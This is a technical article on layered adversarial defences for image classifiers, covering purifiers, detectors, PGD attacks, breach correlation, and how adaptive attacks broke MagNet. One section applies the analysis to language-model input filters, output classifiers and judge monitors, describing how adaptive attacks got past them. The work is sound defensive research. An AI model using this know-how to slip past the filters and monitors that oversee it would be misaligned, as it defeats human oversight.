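# Joint failure of layered adversarial defences: purifiers, detectors and attackers who adapt to both

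## Purifiers, detectors and attackers who know about them

*Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. A layered adversarial defence, or *stack*, is a set of safeguards against them that every input must pass through before the model's answer counts. For image classifiers, two kinds of layer are common. A *purifier* alters each input to remove adversarial changes before the classifier receives it. A *detector* scores each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Designers combine layers in the hope that one will stop what another lets through. An attack that gets past a layer is a *breach* of that layer, and a *joint failure* occurs when the same input breaches two or more layers.

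### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each of its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the change, but it made the image classifier GoogLeNet label the panda a "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

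Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the *n* pixel values. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight, and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one, raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and weights of size 0.01 (figures picked for illustration), the score rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same method to work, and the attack they built on that assumption fooled a wide range of models. This difference between random and chosen changes is also why a defence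 that copes well with random noise may still do badly against an attacker.

The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. An altered image x′ stays within budget if no pixel value differs from its value in the original image x by more than ε, which papers write as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four levels. A limit is necessary because without one the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the answer "gibbon" would be correct.

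The size of the perturbation budget affects what a result means. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that at 16/255, a common choice, wrong answers may come from plain damage to the picture, and they use 4/255 for their main tests. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, admit that real attackers need not respect any such limit. They defend the convention on the grounds that a system that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a system that withstands those small changes may still fail under realistic conditions.

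Newer and larger models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, pictures of two smartwatches and asked for buying advice. All six recommended the Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung. The researchers then altered the Apple picture by at most 4/255, so that publicly available image encoders represented it much like a toy watch made of candy. Most of the models reversed their advice, although the researchers had no access to their parameters. Pictures with prominent printed text were harder to attack, and the researchers raised this limit to 32/255 for photographs of labelled packages.

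### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to find an adversarial example is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. PGD needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse from the defender's point of view. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and then repeats three steps:

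1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient indicates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
2. Take a step. Every pixel value moves by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original returns to the nearest allowed value.

In one line, with Π for the projection and y for the true label:

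xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

If a pixel has the value 120 and the attack has a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, the pixel may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. If it starts at 120 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it reaches 124 after four steps, and projection holds it there until the gradient changes sign. Wang and colleagues ran 40 such steps against purifiers. The panda attack takes only one step, of size ε.

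Some evidence supports using PGD to test defences. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. The experiments do not rule out rare, isolated inputs with a much higher loss.

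PGD raises whatever loss the attacker chooses, which matters more for layered defences. If the loss covers only the classifier, nothing steers the search away from inputs that a detector would reject. This is why Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the choice of loss the key component of any attack tailored to a defence.

### The stack and its success condition

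Let f be the classifier, g the purifier, d the detector's score and τ its threshold. The basic stack follows one rule:

*reject x if d(x) exceeds τ; otherwise output f(g(x)).*

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) is an early defence of this kind. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained only on harmless images. It reproduces harmless images nearly unchanged but tends to alter adversarial ones. The distance between an image and its copy can serve as d(x), and the copy can serve as the purified image g(x). The defender sets τ by running harmless images through the detector and deciding what share of them it may wrongly reject, which is called the *false-positive rate*.

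An attack on an image x with true label y succeeds if the attacker finds an x′ within the budget such that

*d(x′) ≤ τ and f(g(x′)) ≠ y.*

In words, the attack succeeds when the stack does not reject x′ and its final answer for that same x′ is wrong. The attack fails if the detector flags x′, even when the purified image fools the classifier, or if x′ passes the detector but gets the right label.

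Defenders do not always arrange the layers in this order, and the order changes the attacker's task.

| Order | Rule | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on the raw input | reject if d(x) > τ, otherwise f(g(x)) | d(x′) ≤ τ and f(g(x′)) ≠ y |
| Detector on the purified input | reject if d(g(x)) > τ, otherwise f(g(x)) | d(g(x′)) ≤ τ and f(g(x′)) ≠ y |
| Detector as a switch | f(x) if d(x) ≤ τ, otherwise f(g(x)) | d(x′) ≤ τ and f(x′) ≠ y, or d(x′) > τ and f(g(x′)) ≠ y |

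An attacker has to hide the whole perturbation from a detector that runs on the raw input. If the detector runs on the purified input instead, it can't respond to anything the purifier has removed, which may include the traces it needs. Both conditions then concern a single image, g(x′). MagNet also includes a detector that falls between these two arrangements. It compares the classifier's outputs on the raw and purified images and rejects the input if they differ too much, so purification has to run before the decision to reject.

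Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) proposed the switch in *DDAD* because, they argue, rejection throws away usable data, which matters where images are scarce, as with rare diseases. Their system sends unflagged inputs straight to the classifier and purifies flagged ones instead of rejecting them. An attacker thus has two routes to a wrong answer, and one of them bypasses the purifier.

The success condition counts a rejection as a win for the defence, as Meng and Chen do when they score attacked images. This makes sense only if the false-positive rate is considered too, since a detector that rejected every image would have a perfect record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that catching 70% of adversarial examples meant rejecting 40% of harmless images, which is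 too many for almost any deployment.

Purifiers sometimes spoil harmless images. Wang and colleagues placed DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in front of a standard classifier. With no attack, 4.8% of the answers were wrong. If an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that end in a breach, counts every wrong answer, it should be reported alongside the error rate without an attack.

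### What the attacker may know

Some attackers know nothing of the defence, so they optimise against the classifier f alone and submit the result. Carlini and Wagner call this the zero-knowledge case. Meng and Chen use "black-box" for a similar attacker, who knows the classifier completely but not the parameters of the defence. Elsewhere "black-box" often means an attacker with no inside knowledge even of the classifier, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how hard a test was.

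An attacker may know some parts of a defence and not others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time, and permission to send queries. It argues that a convincing test gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and permission to send queries. Carlini and Wagner's partial-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but does not have the detector itself. This attacker trains a substitute in the same way on other data, attacks the substitute, and hopes the attack also works on the original.

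In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full access to the defence's parameters and gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming this access by default, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

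The last case is an attacker who has access only to a public defence similar to the target. A company may keep its purifier private, but the method is often published in a paper, and code for similar purifiers can be downloaded. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker optimises the attack on one of these similar purifiers, the *surrogate*, and uses the result unchanged on the private system. In the strict version that Wang and colleagues study, the attacker has full access to a single surrogate but no access to the target, not even to send test queries.

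In MagNet's own tests, accuracy depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the defence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, MagNet classified more than 99% of adversarial examples correctly for nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know its parameters. Accuracy fell to 0% under a stronger attack by someone with full knowledge of the defence. It recovered to 80% when the defence picked at random from several autoencoders and the attacker could not tell which one was in use.

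### Why a test against an unaware attacker says little

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Carlini and Wagner compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on MNIST, using a detector made by retraining the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. The detector caught 98.5% of the non-adaptive attacks. When they aimed the same attack algorithm at the retrained model, the attack succeeded every time. The average distance between the original and altered images grew by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

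Inputs that passed the detector therefore already existed slightly further out, but the unaware attack did not search for them. A search that optimises against f alone returns only the inputs it happens to reach, and these can share features that a detector learns to recognise. The 98.5% figure applies to those inputs and provides very little evidence about the many others within reach, which are the ones a defender should worry about.

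Purifiers show the same gap, even when the attacker has no access to the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 4/255, the classifier behind DiffPure got 4.8% of images wrong with no attack and 6.0% wrong under ordinary PGD against the bare classifier. The error rate rose to 63.6% when the attacker optimised through a different, public purifier. Someone who had run only the first attack would have concluded that DiffPure was an almost complete defence.

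Many real attackers are unaware of the defence or lazy, and stopping them is worth something. But that protection lasts only until somebody works out a better attack and shares the code, and the 98.5% figure can't be used to predict when that will happen. Carlini and colleagues call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The only clear conclusion such a test supports is that a defence that fails it will also fail the harder tests.

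An evaluation can also be called adaptive and still be too weak. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. Yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, often because the original testers had reused an attack built for a different defence. A low attack success rate shows only that the attacks tried did not work, so it is stronger evidence when the testers tried harder to break the defence.

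### The same pattern in language models

Safeguards for language models have a similar structure. An input filter, like a detector, scores the user's prompt and may refuse it. Other defences act like purifiers, rewriting the prompt or perturbing it at random before the model receives it. An output classifier checks the finished answer and can block it. To get through all of these, a single prompt must pass the filter, keep its effect after rewriting, and draw out a harmful answer that the output classifier misses. The attacker can write any text, with no close equivalent of ε as a limit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and reached more than 90% against most of them. They attacked each defence separately, so their figures don't show how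 well a full stack would resist such attacks.

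## The probability argument for stacking, and what an attacker does to it

A stack of defences might hold even if attackers can break each one separately, because a single input would have to get past every layer at once. The usual argument for stacking is that, if the layers miss attacks independently, their miss rates multiply. If one layer misses a share p₁ of attacks and a second misses a share p₂, both miss the same attack with probability p₁·p₂. Two layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%.

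On this reasoning, designers could build a very strong defence from mediocre layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique can guarantee enough safety, and notes that OpenAI names layering, or *defence in depth*, as a core principle. But multiplying the layers' miss rates is correct only if a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes defence in depth as relying on this independence, but stacking two layers does not by itself make them independent.

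### The exact formula for two layers

Suppose a tester runs the same attacked inputs through two layers and records, for each layer, a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, give the exact share of inputs that both layers miss:

p₁·p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the *breach correlation*, the correlation between the two yes-or-no records. Many papers write it as φ. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, since the joint miss rate equals p₁·p₂ plus the covariance of the two records, which is ρ times the product of their standard deviations.

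If each layer misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, 5.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 the second layer is still worth having, because it stops 45% of what the first one misses, but it would stop 90% if the layers failed independently. Correlations of roughly this size do occur. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

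The correlation reaches 1 only if the two records are identical, which is impossible when one layer misses more often than the other. Suppose one layer misses 2% of attacks and the other 20%, and the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is 2%, so the weaker layer adds nothing, yet ρ is only 0.29. The many attacks that only the weaker layer misses keep the correlation down. For p₁ ≤ p₂ the ceiling is

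ρ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

Yang also reports the correlation as a fraction of its maximum possible value, because a reader could easily mistake a correlation of 0.29 for mild dependence. In this example, the fraction would be 1.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone stacked defences around a classifier. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, hoping to make different mistakes, and a vote among the versions decides each answer. For Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked without discussing the project, and every program ran on the same million random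 inputs.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) estimates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared mistakes.

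Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, but its main result has held up in a recent repetition. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

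Why should people who never spoke to each other make the same mistakes? Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which the answer is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

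(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the familiar product. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, programs that fail independently on each given input still fail together more often overall than the product predicts.

The same thing can happen with attacked images. Suppose each of two layers misses 2% of attacks on 90% of images and 82% on the other 10%. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers miss independently within each group of images, the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, and ρ is 0.64. This can happen even if the layers share no code or training data.

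A direct shared cause can also dominate the result, even a rare one. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats the failure of two protection barriers as the sum of a common-cause part and an independent part. If a common cause defeats both barriers with probability q, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the total is

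q + (1 − q) · q₁ · q₂

Suppose each barrier fails independently with probability q₁ = q₂ = 1%, and a common cause defeats both with probability q = 0.1%. The total probability that both fail is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that multiplying q₁ by q₂ gives. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 0.10%, whereas removing the common cause would reduce it to 0.01%, so a designer in this position should look for what the barriers share instead of improving each one.

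### From average failures to a search

The rates so far are averages over some stream of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same mathematics to two intrusion detectors, A and B, which watch a computer network for signs of attack. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are their chances of missing attack x, and P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, both miss the next attack with probability

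Σ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x)

Nobody chooses P(x) to cause harm when faults are accidental, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control it. An attacker who knows both detectors can put all the probability on whichever x makes θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) largest. The average is then a poor guide to the risk, which depends on the worst input the attacker can find.

Even a single layer has no fixed miss rate p, because the rate depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks prompts containing improbable text. It blocked all 100 prompts that carried one fixed adversarial suffix, but none of the 100 that a different attack had optimised while keeping them fluent.

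Even if layers fail independently, stacking them offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two layers independently misses 1% of candidate changes to an image. Then one candidate in 10,000 passes both, and an attacker who tries N random candidates succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

| Layers | Candidates that pass all layers | Success within 1,000 tries | Success within 100,000 tries |
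|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | almost certain |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Each extra layer multiplies the expected number of tries by 100. That helps against an attacker who must submit every candidate to a live system, especially if the operator limits queries or blocks accounts after repeated rejections. It helps much less against an attacker who has a copy of the stack and can run it as often as their hardware allows.

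Blind guessing is also a very poor way to search, as the linear example of the panda showed. An attacker with useful gradients for both layers can search for an input that passes both, and may find one in far fewer steps than the table suggests.

### Whether the missed inputs overlap

For an attacker who can search, the joint miss rate matters less than whether any jointly missed input exists within the budget. For a stack with its detector on the raw input, take an image x with true label y and define two sets of altered images:

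- A: every x′ within ε of x that the detector accepts, so d(x′) ≤ τ;
- B: every x′ within ε of x that the classifier gets wrong after purification, so f(g(x′)) ≠ y.

If the layers use no randomness, a successful attack on this image exists exactly when A and B overlap. The share of images with an overlap is the highest success rate any attacker could reach at that budget. Increasing ε can only enlarge the two sets, so it can create an overlap but never remove one. If a layer draws fresh random numbers for each input, membership becomes probabilistic, and the attacker looks for an x′ that gets past the layers often enough.

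A low joint miss rate does not show that no altered image can pass both layers. At a budget of 4/255, most of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture can take nine levels, so the number of possible altered images has more than 143,000 digits. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them passed both layers, no random test would ever find one, yet the number of successful attacks would still have more than 143,000 digits.

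Breach correlation has the same limitation, because its value depends on which inputs the tester tried, while the overlap depends only on the layers, the image and the budget. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar distinction for two programs whose behaviour is completely known. Each program fails on a fixed set of inputs, and the input probabilities determine only how often both fail on the same input in ordinary use. Two layers can therefore show ρ = 0 on a test set and still share a weakness that an attacker can use every time. Yang found almost no correlation between a rule-based filter and language-model judges, but warns deployers not to treat that result as protection against "an attack aimed at the joint miss set".

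Overlap also provides the best argument for stacking. A and B can both be large without overlapping. Suppose that only strong, structured changes survive a purifier, and the detector reacts to exactly those changes. An attacker could then easily breach either layer alone but never both together. Littlewood and Strigini call this *tailored diversity*, where each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Ideally, the layers have no common failures, which is better than independence. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.11 between their failures.

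This also means the two layers that perform best alone may not make the best pair. A weaker detector that catches attacks the purifier misses can add more protection than a stronger one that catches attacks the purifier already removes.

Even when the layers' weaknesses overlap, finding the overlap may take a lot of effort. Littlewood and Strigini compare two attacks on a group of N servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all of them takes about N times the effort of breaking into one. If they all run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into the rest takes little extra effort. A stack may resemble either case. It might force an attacker to use a larger budget, more queries or much more computing time, and some attackers will give up.

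The argument for stacking can be sound, but only for particular layers and with evidence about how they fail. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. A purifier and a detector that work on different principles may well have different blind spots, but those blind spots may still overlap, and an attacker needs only one input that falls in both.

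### Layers that reject and layers that alter

Detectors and purifiers differ in what they can do to the set of successful attacks. With the classifier alone, the attacker succeeds with any x′ in the budget for which f(x′) ≠ y. A detector that only rejects inputs can remove attacks from this set but cannot add any, because it leaves the classifier's answer to every other input unchanged. The same holds for each further detector if the rest of the stack stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that when one alarm is enough, adding intrusion detectors can only increase the share of attacks they catch.

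A purifier offers no such guarantee. It replaces the condition f(x′) ≠ y with f(g(x′)) ≠ y, and the new set of successful inputs need not lie inside the old one. Some images that used to fool the classifier now get the right label, but the purifier may alter others enough that the classifier mislabels images it would have labelled correctly. This can happen to harmless images by accident, and an attacker can search for such inputs on purpose. A purifier may still remove far more successful attacks than it adds, but only testing it together with the classifier can show that.

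The guarantee also does not hold for detectors that do more than reject images. In DDAD, the detector sends flagged images to the purifier, so an attacker may want an image to be flagged if its purified version would be misclassified.

Altering an input also complicates the two-layer formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the formula describes two layers that receive the same input side by side, while in a deployed stack a layer that changes the input also changes what later layers receive. The formula still holds if the tester defines both misses in terms of the original x′ and measures them inside the assembled stack. It can fail if the tester uses a detector's miss rate on raw images for a detector that receives purified ones.

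### How false alarms add up

An attack must pass every detector, but one detector is enough to reject a harmless image. Stacking therefore pushes the two kinds of error in opposite directions. If k detectors each reject a share a of harmless images, independently of one another, the stack rejects

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a = 5% and independent false alarms, two detectors together reject 9.75% of harmless images and five reject 22.6%. Correlation between detectors makes attacks harder to catch, but it reduces these false rejections. Two detectors reject about 7.4% of harmless images if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, and 5% if they always agree. Near-duplicate detectors add few false alarms and little protection for the same reason, which is that they flag mostly the same images.

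Adding up separately measured rates can also give the wrong total when some layers change the input to others. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the individual layers that a seven-layer language-model stack containing such layers would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

Operators who add a detector will probably loosen the thresholds, because few will accept more false alarms. To keep the total false-positive rate at 5% with two independent detectors, each may reject only about 2.5% of harmless images. The first detector then accepts some inputs that it used to reject, and the second may accept them too, so the guarantee that adding a detector cannot help the attacker no longer applies. Comparing the number of breaches with one detector and with two is fair only if both defences have the same total false-positive rate.

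## Why a purifier and a detector can miss the same input

Many purifiers and detectors rely on the same assumption, that adversarial inputs lie away from normal data and that a model trained on normal data can be used to identify them. Some designs also use the same network for purification and detection. An adversarial input that this network does not distinguish from normal data can then get past both layers.

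### The assumption that adversarial inputs are abnormal

An image made of random pixel values looks like static, because natural images fill only a tiny, structured part of the space of all possible images. Researchers call this part the *manifold* of normal data. Meng and Chen built MagNet on the view that adversarial examples very probably lie off this manifold. If so, a detector can reject images far from the manifold, and a purifier can move nearby images back onto it.

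Nobody can write down the manifold of, say, cat photographs, so the defender approximates it with a model trained on normal images. Meng and Chen define an adversarial example as an image that the classifier gets wrong and that would not occur naturally, which makes the first half of the assumption true by definition. But a trained autoencoder won't necessarily treat such an image differently from a normal one. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce normal images and puts no direct limit on how well it reproduces others. A network that copied every input perfectly would have no training error and would detect nothing. Designers try to prevent this by forcing the image through a narrow layer or adding noise to the training inputs. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 relied on noise and had no layer that shrank the image.

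Harmless images can be abnormal too. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) measured how far various images lay from normal data in the internal features of one deepfake classifier, a model that judges whether a picture of a face is real or fake. Heavily compressed JPEGs of real photographs lay further out than adversarial images in about 98% of comparisons, and lightly compressed ones in about 82%. A threshold strict enough to catch those adversarial images would have rejected most of the compressed photographs.

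### One network as both detector and purifier

The clearest case of a shared weakness is a stack whose detector measures *reconstruction error*, the distance between an image and its purified copy:

d(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖

Suppose an altered image x′ fools the classifier and the purifier happens to leave it exactly as it is, so that g(x′) = x′. Then

d(x′) = 0 ≤ τ and f(g(x′)) = f(x′) ≠ y.

The detector accepts x′ because its score is the lowest possible, and the classifier receives the attack intact. Changing the threshold cannot help.

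An attack can succeed even if the purifier g changes the adversarial image x′. The detector accepts only inputs with ‖x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ τ, so the purifier moves every accepted input by at most τ. If the classifier is wrong on every image within τ of an accepted x′, purification cannot correct the answer.

A linear classifier illustrates how much margin the attacker needs. Suppose it answers wrongly whenever the score w·x + b is positive. If the purifier moves an accepted image by at most τ, the score changes by at most ‖w‖·τ. With ‖w‖ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the purifier can lower the score by at most 0.2, so every accepted input with a starting score above 0.2 is still misclassified after purification. Lowering τ never lets more attacks through, but the remaining successful attacks are those the purifier changes least.

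The defender could use one autoencoder, g₁, for detection and another, g₂, for purification. By the triangle inequality, the purifier then moves an accepted input by at most

τ + ‖g₁(x′) − g₂(x′)‖.

The second term is the distance between the two networks' outputs, so a separate purifier can make larger repairs only where those outputs differ. Two autoencoders with the same design and training images may agree on many of the inputs that matter.

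Whether a suitable x′ exists within the perturbation budget depends on the particular networks.

### Comparing answers before and after purification

A detector can instead compare f(x) with f(g(x)), as one of MagNet's does. This catches an attack that fools the classifier only on the raw image, because purification changes the output. However, a stack that outputs f(g(x)) would have returned the right label even without the detector. The table lists what comparing only the labels adds to such a stack.

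| Label of the raw image | Label of the purified image | Detector | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | rejects | none, since the purifier had already repaired the answer |
| right | wrong | rejects | stops an error that the purifier introduced |
| wrong | wrong, but different | rejects | stops the attack |
| wrong | the same wrong label | accepts | none, and the attack succeeds |

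To get past a detector that compares the classifier's labels before and after purification, the attacker has to produce the same wrong label both times. A reconstruction-error detector doesn't impose this constraint, because it measures only how much purification changes the image, and a small change may still flip the label. The comparison detector, however, accepts large changes to the image if the label stays the same. An adversarial image that the purifier leaves unchanged passes both detectors.

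MagNet's version for CIFAR-10 compares the classifier's class probabilities before and after purification, which is stricter than comparing labels. Meng and Chen found that this fails when the classifier is very confident, because the top class gets a probability near 1 both times. They divided the classifier's raw scores by 10 in one detector and by 40 in another to make the remaining differences visible.

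Kim and colleagues tested the same idea on six modern deepfake classifiers, all built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Their purifier was a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and their detection score was the resulting change in the classifier's raw output. With the best of the six, EFFORT, a random adversarial image scored higher than a random clean one 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the source of the images. Guessing would give 50%. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 80 lowered the range to 58–79%, and at quality 70 or below the signal was close to useless.

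The filter has no learned model of normal images, which avoids one shared weakness, but the classifier still supplies both the final answer and the detection score. Kim and colleagues warn that an input crafted against EFFORT "could plausibly evade both", but none of their attacks tried to keep the detection score low.

### MagNet's claims and how they failed

MagNet uses both kinds of detector, and *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the autoencoder as the essential component of both MagNet's detector and its purifier. On CIFAR-10, all of MagNet's autoencoders have the same architecture. Meng and Chen say they did this for convenience and that more variety would help.

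Meng and Chen expected each layer to stop attacks that the other missed, and their tests on CIFAR-10 seemed to confirm this. They used an attack built with knowledge of the classifier alone and varied how confidently wrong the classifier had to be. Low-confidence attacks stayed close to the original image, and the purifier repaired most of them. High-confidence attacks needed larger changes, and the detectors caught most of those. Protection dipped in between, which they call a "window of opportunity" for the attacker, but MagNet still stopped over 80% of attacks at every confidence level. Across ten types of attack it stopped at least 76%, but it lowered accuracy on normal images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

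None of those attacks tried to get past both layers. Meng and Chen tested an attacker who knew how they had trained MagNet but not its parameters, but their attack algorithm could handle only one network, so they removed the detectors. In this test, MagNet kept about 80% accuracy by picking its purifier at random from eight autoencoders.

That 80% is a poor measure of how different the autoencoders were. The attacker optimised against one of the eight at a time. Accuracy was about 0% when the defence happened to pick the same one and about 92% when it picked any other. The defence picked another one seven times out of eight, so the average had to be about 81%. The test did not include an attacker who optimised against several autoencoders at once.

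Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own as stand-ins for MagNet's. They used all 32 together to search for images that would pass the detectors and still fool the classifier after purification. They then tested those images on a separately trained MagNet whose parameters the attack had not used. To allow for differences between the stand-ins and the target, they made their own detectors stricter, rejecting 1% of normal images rather than the target's 0.1%.

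The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, each time producing a wrong label that Carlini and Wagner had chosen at random in advance. MagNet forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes to the images, but the changes remained small. The average distance from the original image rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, a distance of 0.45 is about two levels out of 255 per value.

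This is direct evidence of joint failure, because each successful image passed the detectors and fooled the classifier after purification. It also fits the reconstruction-error argument. An image passes that type of detector only if the detector's autoencoder changes it by no more than the threshold. Carlini and Wagner did not report how far the purifier moved the successful images, so we can only infer that it left them nearly unchanged too.

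An attacker can also exploit the changes a purifier makes. Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN, a purifier trained to turn adversarial images back into normal ones, with a 100% success rate. Purification increased the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8 and made faint lines in them more pronounced. APE-GAN had no detector, but a reconstruction-error detector might catch some attacks of this kind, since they depend on the purifier making a visible change.

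### The size of the correction as a warning sign

*FlowPure*, a newer purifier by Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), has a detection score that closely resembles reconstruction error. They trained a network on pairs of adversarial and clean images to predict the direction and distance from the adversarial image to the clean one, which they call the velocity, v. *FlowPure* purifies an image by following v in ten small steps, and its detection score is the squared length of v at the start. Collaert and colleagues expect v to be larger at the start for adversarial images because these images lie off the manifold.

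If FlowPure took one full step, the purified image would be x + v(x), and the detection score would equal the squared reconstruction error. An attacker who made the initial velocity small would then both evade the detector and prevent a large correction. The argument is weaker with ten steps, because the network predicts a new velocity at each step and may still correct the image later.

Collaert and colleagues tested the detector only on attackers who knew the classifier but did not know about the purifier. It separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly. It did less well on an attack that makes smaller changes, since many of those images had velocities as low as those of clean images. A purifier trained on that attack restored the right label for 94.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so in this case the purifier could make up for the weaker detection.

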